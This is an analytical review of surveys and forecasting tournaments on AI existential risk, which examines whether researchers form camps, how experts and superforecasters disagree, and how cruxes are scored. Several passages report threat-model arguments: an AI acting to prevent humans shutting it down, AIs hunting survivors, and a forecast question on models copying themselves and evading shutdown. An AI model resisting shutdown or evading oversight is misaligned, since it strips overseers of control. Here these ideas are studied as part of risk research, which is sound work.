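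No option covered power concentration. A respondent who expected a permanent AI-backed dictatorship could have put it under "misuse" or "other". The "other" category is also hard to interpret because a few of the scenarios respondents described in it were variations on the first three.

### Did individuals back one scenario?

Nearly equal averages could come from six equal-sized camps, each certain of a different scenario, or from 75 people who each considered all the scenarios equally likely. Clarke and colleagues calculated that the six camps would produce an average distance from the mean of about 28 percentage points. The actual distance was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. They correctly conclude that researchers disagreed considerably, but this doesn't show that the researchers formed camps that each favored one scenario less strongly.

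In the table, "mild camps" means each respondent puts 56% on a favourite option and about 9% on each of the other five. "Random division" means each respondent splits 100% among the six options at random, with every split equally likely.

| Answers on the superintelligence scenario | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 5% | 20% | 13 points |
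| Six mild camps | 9% | 9% | 13 points |
| Random division | 6% | 24% | 11 points |

The real answers look much more like random division than like the camps in the table. Real camps would be messier than those, so this doesn't rule them out, but the spread that Clarke and colleagues found can be explained without them.

Respondents favoured some scenarios over others slightly more than random division would suggest. Sixty-four percent gave 10% or less to each of at least three scenarios, compared with at most 48% under random division, though part of the difference may be rounding, since 10% is a popular answer. This left them at least 70% for the other three options. Many respondents therefore seem to have considered about half the list unlikely without settling on a single answer.

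For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, which means at least five people in total were that confident in one scenario. But no more than about one respondent in eight can have been that confident in the superintelligence scenario, because otherwise the average distance from the mean would have exceeded 13 points. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a summary posted under the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that individual researchers "were opinionated". That seems fair if it means that they didn't rate every scenario equally, but most were far from believing in a single scenario.

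Researchers could still form two broad camps, one expecting some form of misalignment and the other expecting something else. The median of 50% for misalignment doesn't rule this out, since a sample where half said 0% and half said 100% could have the same median.

Correlations between the scenarios are more informative about whether researchers fall into camps. If half of the researchers divided their 100% at random among the three misalignment scenarios, and half divided it at random among the other three options, any two misalignment scenarios would correlate at +.25, and a misalignment scenario would correlate with war or misuse at −.5. With no camps, every pair would correlate at −.2 because the answers must add up to 100%. Clarke told a reader who asked that the actual correlations were only weak. That counts against such a sharp split, though Clarke added that the correlations might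 have been stronger if respondents hadn't skipped scenarios they had barely considered.

The respondents also had little confidence in their estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die). With so little confidence, they could easily rate a different scenario as most likely if asked again a month later.

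The definition of catastrophe may have made the responses noisier. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A LessWrong commenter noted that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. Clarke and colleagues intended to include such cases, but acknowledged that respondents may not have realised this.

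### Estimates by organisation

Two researchers can agree about which scenario is most likely and still disagree enormously about whether any catastrophe will happen. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions about the overall risk to roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (38%). One question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. The other gave the cause as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, which is close to misalignment risk. Answers to that one varied a lot by employer:

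| Affiliation given | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |

MIRI's staff come closer to a camp than any other group in these surveys, at least in how worried they were. But the group had only five people, and their worry is unsurprising because MIRI's research aimed to prevent this outcome. Across the whole sample, individual estimates ranged from 2% or below to 96% or above, with some in every quarter of the range.

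The difference between research areas was much less clear. Among researchers from five of the organisations, 10 of the 15 who worked on technical safety gave more than 10% on the first question, as did one of the four who worked only on strategy. Chance could easily produce that gap, since the strategy group had only four people. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of researchers at these organisations would give more than 10%, but only 58% of the 19 did.

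The question about deployers' intentions also shows how easy it is to conflate misalignment with misuse. One respondent pointed out that the people deploying an AI might want something terrible, in which case the future could be better if the AI disobeyed. The respondent estimated 56% on what seemed the intended reading and 38% on the literal one.

Clarke and colleagues also asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was from any cause, including misuse and war. Their respondents gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. Bensinger's respondents gave higher estimates for misalignment alone, with a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. Since Clarke's question already included misalignment, the two surveys must differ in their respondents or in how the questions were asked.

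Who responded and which answers they were offered probably both matter. Of the people who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. But leaving out those five would only lower Bensinger's mean from 40% to about 35%. Bensinger also noticed that Clarke and colleagues had offered a list of possible answers, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low estimates seem more normal. Readers unaware of these differences might conclude from the results that the field contained an alarmed group and a calm one, even though the surveys drew on several of the same organisations.

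### Surveys since 2024

Both surveys predate ChatGPT and are now more useful as history than as a description of the field. No survey from 2024 to 2026 seems to have both measured how likely AI safety researchers think misalignment, misuse and power concentration each are and shown how each person's answers relate to one another. Several have done part of this.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the largest recent sample, about 125 alignment researchers surveyed by the company AE Studio. Nearly all of them responded to a post on LessWrong. They were most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous behaviour and studying how models work internally, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment, and about two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.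 These views on research and policy don't show which of the three risks the researchers expect, because someone could want a pause out of fear of any of them.

Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what other alignment researchers believed. Respondents expected other researchers to think that AGI would arrive within five years and that safety work was incompatible with making AI more capable, but most of them believed neither. If researchers misjudge their own field like this, their descriptions of its camps are weak evidence that the camps exist.

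AE Studio found a similar mistake among about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They predicted that others in the movement would rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but respondents rated global health and animal welfare higher. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* cautioned that "promising" may not mean "most important", because people may use the word for causes that are still small.

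Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports a larger poll of the same movement, in which answers about climate change were polarised. Over a third of respondents put it near the top, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding. But for mental health, 67% chose an answer between "some" and "significant" resources. Asking the movement about each AI risk separately could show whether opinions on those risks are split in the same way.

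*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is the survey that comes closest to comparing the three risks. It covers 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, an event the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, and who answered in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, and the report describes a secondary cluster at 50% and above.

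That cluster is weak evidence for a camp of pessimists. A smooth beta curve with the same mean and spread as the answers would put the middle half of respondents between about 14% and 52%, and the actual range was 14% to 50%. The curve would also put about six people at 70% or higher, and there were nine. It fits less well at the centre, where its median is 30%. Some of the cluster may exist because many people say "50%" when they are very unsure.

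Attendees also said whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more):

- Human takeover enabled by AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it.
- Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and people who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

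The question was about changes to current spending, so the answers don't show that these leaders now fear dictators more than misaligned AI. Someone could think misaligned AI is the greater danger and still want additional money to go elsewhere. One attendee considered all the issues extremely important and rated them by how neglected they seemed. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought governments would probably deal with it.

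The difference between people with short and long timelines is more interesting because it links two beliefs held by the same person. But the split at 2032 is close to the group's median date for AGI, 2033, and dividing any continuous scale near the middle creates two groups. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, but only weakly (r = −.25, n = 59, 95% confidence interval from about −.48 to just above zero).

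Attendees also disagreed about what the question on overall risk meant. Some didn't count disempowerment as a loss if human values survived it, and one put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as "doom". Two people with the same expectations about the future could therefore give very different estimates of the risk.

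Two other projects asked about several kinds of risk. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts. Many saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but McLean found more disagreement with that view than expected. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts, most of whom were not required to have worked on safety, to rate 24 risks for probability and severity. The five they judged likely to do the most severe harm within five years included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. Because the same people rated every risk, their individual answers, unlike a ranking of group averages, could show whether those who worry most about one of these risks worry less about the others.

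### How the field selects its members

All of these samples are small, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* seems to have included only about seven safety researchers. Selection bias is a harder problem because a larger sample wouldn't remove it. Organisations that work on a risk tend to hire people who already believe in it, and people who stop believing in it tend to leave. Other professions select for other worries. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, 72% of US national security respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats.

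The Summit survey drew the same complaint. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people from a single cluster of opinion, then given them widely read memos arguing for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for many of those memos, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed five clusters that the event might have under-represented, including MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI and academic machine learning. The list groups people mostly by institution and strategy, so it gives little information about which catastrophe each cluster expects.

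Selection can even create the appearance of rival camps. Suppose half of a population worries about misalignment and half about misuse, the two worries are independent, and everyone with at least one of them goes into AI safety while nobody else does. A third of the field will then worry only about misalignment, a third only about misuse and a third about both, so the two worries will correlate at −.5 within the field. Real recruitment is much less strict, but it would still push the correlation downward. If a survey found safety researchers divided between the two risks, it would therefore need a comparison group from outside the field to show that the division existed before people joined.

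## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike surveys of AI safety researchers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a comparison group from outside the field. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited both domain experts and generalist superforecasters. From June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast how likely AI, nuclear war and other threats were to devastate humanity, and tried to persuade one another.

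The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, writing with the institute. Hadshar, also writing with the institute, gives the numbers the other way round. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 Hadshar reports. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest included 14 specialists in nuclear risk and 15 in existential risk generally.

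### Stages, prizes and definitions

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the two groups worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Teams also wrote up the best argument for their median forecast, along with arguments for higher and lower ones. Morris, in another post for the institute, puts the total written at more than five million words.

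The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. It used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, because participants would have to wait too long for a prize and could not be paid after human extinction. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. This method rewards people for understanding what others believe, and people who are good at that may or may not be good at predicting the future.

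The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. A world in which AI systems permanently ruled over billions of people would count as neither, although AI Impacts' questions about "severe disempowerment" would include it. The tournament's questions also didn't separate misalignment from misuse.

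Hadshar reports these medians:

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap shrinks as the date gets later. A disagreement about timing would produce this pattern, because people who expect the same danger at different times disagree most about early dates.

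The groups seem to disagree much less about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be. Superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe, and for AI experts the ratio is 25%. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' ratio is about 2% (0.074% for extinction and 4% for catastrophe). Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that people rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

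Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and experts of all kinds put it at 6%. For a catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters gave 9% and experts 20%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives these totals in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Later in the interview, he mistakenly quotes the 6% and 1% extinction figures as the estimates for AI alone.

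### The spread within each group

The eightfold difference between the medians is small compared with the differences among superforecasters. Excluding answers of zero, their highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. At least a tenth of them gave less than 0.00002%, or one in five million, and the median superforecaster's estimate was at least 19,000 times as high as theirs.

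Among the 29 AI experts who answered the same question, two gave far lower estimates than the rest. The other 27 estimates were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and near certainty. A perfectly even spread over that range has a median of about 3%, the same median the institute reports for the whole group.

If the 27 experts were spread evenly, about five of them gave less than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Adding the two outliers makes seven of 29, or about a quarter. It would be half if the two groups had the same distribution. As a rough estimate, then, three quarters of the AI experts were more worried than the typical superforecaster.

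The organisers also compared the third of participants with the highest estimates of extinction risk from AI (the "AI-concerned" group) with the third with the lowest (the "AI-skeptic" group). Their median estimates were 7.5% and 0.01%, a 750-fold difference. This difference doesn't show that participants formed two separate camps, because leaving out the middle third creates a gap even when opinions vary continuously. If everyone's estimates followed a single bell curve on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, with a standard deviation of one and a half steps, the medians of the top and bottom thirds would differ by about as much.

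Whether superforecasters look like a camp also depends on the chart's scale. On an ordinary percentage scale, half of them cluster just above zero, while the AI experts are scattered. On a logarithmic scale, that cluster spreads across many orders of magnitude. The percentage scale hides real differences, since a one in a thousand chance of extinction is serious and one in a billion isn't, but the logarithmic scale can exaggerate them. Morris says tiny probabilities are unstable because people tend to treat an unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. If forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some of the spread among superforecasters is noise.

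The skew also makes averages unreliable. Among 88 superforecasters, a single answer of 50% raises the mean by 0.57 percentage points, which is more than the group's median. The evenly spread AI experts in the calculation above would have a mean of about 14%, nearly five times their median. A geometric mean would reduce the influence of high answers, but a single answer of zero would make the whole result zero.

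The institute mostly reports medians, which avoid these problems. But a median wouldn't change if the most worried tenth of a group moved from 10% to 90%, so it wouldn't reveal a small camp of people who think extinction is nearly certain.

### General worry or worry about AI

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risk, with high correlations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This doesn't fit a camp formed around AI, whose members should have stood out on AI but given ordinary answers about other dangers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the pattern might come from a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, and not from anything specific to AI.

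Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for most risks, so mixing the two groups could explain some of the correlation, but not much. If experts' estimates averaged a full standard deviation above superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear risk, and the two estimates were uncorrelated within each group, the correlation in the whole sample would be only about .25.

Differences in how people express small probabilities are harder to rule out. One person might write 1% for something they consider extremely unlikely, while another might write 0.0001%, so they would differ on every risk in the tournament even if they felt equally safe. The comparison with biological risk is also weaker because the institute asked how likely engineered or natural pathogens were to cause catastrophe or extinction only once, in a survey after the main tournament, without any team discussion. The main tournament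 left those questions out because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

General worry also doesn't fit some of the experts' other answers, which Williams reports:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of human extinction | 15,000 | 6261 |
| People born from 2023 onwards | 500 billion | 135 billion |
| Chance by 2100 that world production of primary crops falls by at least 70% within three years | about 6% | about 6% |
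| Share of humanity living under autocracy in 2100 | 65.5% | 55% |
| Chance of a life-sustaining space colony by 2100 | 3% | 12.5% |

Experts expected humanity's future to be shorter but freer than superforecasters did, and thought humans were more likely to settle space. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2.75%. Experts seem to have expected a stranger century, in which both disaster and success were more likely. The AI researchers in the UCL survey who thought AGI inevitable were, as a group, similarly worried and eager.

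Some of the disagreement seems specific to AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts put the chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100 at 8% and superforecasters put it at 4%, a twofold difference. Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was only somewhat less likely than such a pandemic, but there the difference was nearly sixfold. A general tendency among experts to give higher numbers could explain both differences only if it were much stronger for AI than for pandemics.

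The two groups nevertheless had similar priorities. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters gave nuclear risk more of the $50 billion after the tournament. Even people who put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% thought the risk deserved more work.

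### Why argument changed few minds

On the questions that divided them most, including the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, the groups disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning. Morris says the institute had expected debate to bring them closer together.

According to Hadshar's summary of the team discussions, sceptics doubted that an AI could manage the logistics of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom it would have little reason to pursue. Others replied that engineered diseases or novel technologies might do it, and that AI systems would need to succeed only once. Sceptics also said that AI would have no ill intent. Their opponents answered with versions of instrumental convergence, arguing that an AI might act first to prevent humans from shutting it down, or use up resources that people need to survive. Participants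 also disagreed about whether societies would keep AI away from critical systems because it was risky or hand over control because it was efficient.

Both groups thought AGI likely by 2100, so the stalemate probably wasn't mainly about whether powerful AI would arrive. According to the institute's report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the superforecasters' doubts didn't come mainly from expecting progress to stall. Astral Codex Ten reads their answers as a roughly 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If that reading is right, replacing the 80% with certainty would raise an extinction estimate of 0.38% only to about 0.48%.

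In its survey after the tournament, the institute examined this more directly by asking people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI.

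But the wording also changed, from extinction caused by AI in the tournament to "human extinction" from any cause in the later question. Superforecasters had put extinction from all causes at 1%, and experts at 6%, without assuming anything about AGI, so the apparent increase might come entirely from counting other causes. Respondents may well have taken the later question to be about AI, and the earlier 6% came from experts in every field, so the match between the earlier and later figures could be a coincidence. Still, the apparent increase is poor evidence that the arrival of AGI is a crux for superforecasters.

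Under the same assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2200 was 3% among superforecasters and 7% among AI experts. The experts' figure is only a little more than twice the superforecasters', which again suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing.

Different expectations about the near future don't seem to explain the split either. Morris writes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-term questions meant to give early warning of the long-term risks. If both groups expect the same results in 2030, getting those results won't show which group is right about 2100.

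Two participants on opposite sides blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the tournament spread persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged him to look at more, but he would have preferred to spend the time on a few key disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the person had other doubts that they never discussed.

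A more sceptical participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, agreed that the format wasn't designed to examine particular disagreements in depth. The commenter wrote that this hardly mattered where people differed by degree, but that the disagreements over AI were fundamental.

Both also had low opinions of the other participants' knowledge. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought many superforecasters were mistaking real progress for hype. The sceptic found that most of the concerned participants had only a surface understanding of machine learning. Each met only some of the 169 participants, and people often assume their opponents are uninformed, so these impressions are weak evidence of anyone's expertise. They do show that both sides could attribute the disagreement to the other side's ignorance, which gave them an easy reason not to change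 their minds.

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. When the institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, most kept their estimates. It then ran a smaller project, only about AI, that gave committed sceptics and worried experts much more time to argue.

### Scoring the forecasts in 2025

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

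| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they clearly aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models probably explains all of them. The evidence is closer in strength to a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

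The institute's original report found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for the three benchmarks in 2030. That needn't conflict with the later scores, because two groups can share a central forecast while one assigns a much higher probability to unusually fast progress.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, though both groups overestimated progress. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected more from the technology they studied than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate only for AI.

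Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters easily beat the educated members of the public who answered the same questions, but individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

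Accuracy was also not significantly correlated with people's estimates of the long-term risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. In a sample of 169 people, a correlation of about .15 would have been significant, so a strong relationship seems unlikely. A moderate one could still be hidden, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

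### Biased experts or blinkered superforecasters?

Karger offers two readings of the split. Experts may be biased and overestimate the risks, or superforecasters may not know enough about them.

Like AI safety researchers, the experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried. The organisers also advertised the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already take existential risk seriously. The climate forecasts give some support to the idea that specialists overestimate how much their own subject will change the world. But selection can't fully explain high estimates of AI risk. AI Impacts invited machine learning authors without mentioning risk, and found a median of 5% among them. In the tournament's public survey, college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, closer to the AI experts than to the superforecasters. However,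 the public's answers to such questions depend heavily on how the question is asked.

Reciprocal scoring gives at most weak support to the superforecasters' view. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

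The other reading is that superforecasters rely too heavily on base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Astral Codex Ten notes that the groups agreed where past data was clear, such as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, and disagreed about things that had never happened. Sceptics in the tournament argued that the internet had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted, and McCluskey could see why someone would view AI as 75 years of overpromising. Relying on that history will mislead forecasters if AI breaks with it, and the Olympiad result suggests that it did mislead superforecasters about AI's abilities.

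The success of the no-change rule shows that base rates are still a good default. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability could be right that AI won't kill everyone. The two readings are also compatible, since experts could be too worried and superforecasters not worried enough.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

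## An adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it fairly likely to work out why they disagreed, over eight weeks in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

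The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search.

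Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people in a large economy wouldn't count. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) that he found the focus on extinction confusing, because he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI.

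### Estimates before and after

| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 80 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% | 31 |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but argument seems to have caused little of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typo, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

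Small shifts in belief are fairly normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. The institute turned the best ideas into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and four that they spent about an hour on.

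The strongest was about METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild"? Here are the answers of one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases the institute gave them:

| | Chance of a yes | Risk estimate now | If yes | If no |
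|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The institute scores the question in four steps:

1. Each person says how likely a yes is.
2. Each person gives the risk estimate they would hold after a yes. The institute then works out the estimate after a no, because the two must average to the person's current estimate.
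3. The institute combines the two chances of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Odds of 0.176 and 0.460 give 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%.
4. It weights the disagreement after each answer by that probability and compares the result with the disagreement today.

The expected gap between Blake and Yael is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point (4.6%) smaller than today's gap.

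Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which moving from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than moving from 15% to 18%. Their measure adds up what each person would gain, in a standard accuracy score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For estimates *a* and *b* it comes to

$$D=(b-a)\left[\ln\frac{b}{1-b}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right]$$

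*D* is 1.135 today, and would be 1.603 if the answer is yes and 0.923 if it is no. The weighted average of those two outcomes is 1.074, about 5.3% below today's value. Rosenberg and colleagues also report a narrowing of 1.2 percentage points, but they seem to have calculated this by applying the 5.3% fall in *D*, which is logarithmic, to the ordinary gap, which makes the figure slightly too large.

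We can expect the gap to narrow only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is. If we weight the outcomes by Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and if we use Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. In general, two people with consistent estimates who agree on the probability of an event can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together. For a question to be a good crux, the two sides must therefore disagree about how likely a yes is, and the answer must matter to their estimates of the risk.

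### How much the best cruxes explained

The METR question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the median pair it accounted for between 5% and 6% of the disagreement. It accounted for much more in some pairs, such as Flint, a sceptic who put the chance of a yes at 1%, and Riley, who put it at 55%. Its answer would remove an expected 23% of their disagreement.

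Answering the question wouldn't lead most pairs to meet in the middle. A yes would move Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by far more than Blake's. Only a no would bring them closer, by lowering Yael's estimate. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought a yes only 1% likely.

The two sides did disagree about the near future, often about things that neither thought important for the risk:

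| Forecast for 2030 | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10% | 80% |
| At least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models from different domains | 14% | 65% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% |
| A twofold gap between Democrats and Republicans in the share calling AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |

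None of these questions was informative for the median member of either group. The groups disagreed widely on the first two, so short-term disagreement alone doesn't make a question a crux.

The scores are also low partly because the sceptics started with low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there's more than a 10% chance that they'll later put it above 1% without contradicting themselves. The institute scored each question separately, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement the answers to several questions would remove together. The 5% is for one question, and the other 95% may still depend partly on what happens in the next few years.

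The answers were also unstable. One question asked whether AIs would kill people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median risk estimate, assuming the answer was yes, was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar version, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. Participants had expected most AI policies to make little difference to their risk estimates, yet several changed their estimates during the project because of policy news. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many of the cruxes are not reliably better than others.

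### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations, and treat lack of engagement and misunderstanding together as the first.

Lack of engagement is unlikely to explain why the disagreement persisted. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, joined moderated one-on-one calls every two weeks, and argued on an online forum. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for AI, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. Field had suggested that scepticism comes largely from not knowing the safety literature, but 80 hours of exposure hardly changed the median sceptic's estimate. But these sceptics had already taken part in a four-month tournament without being persuaded, so their views may be unusually hard to change.

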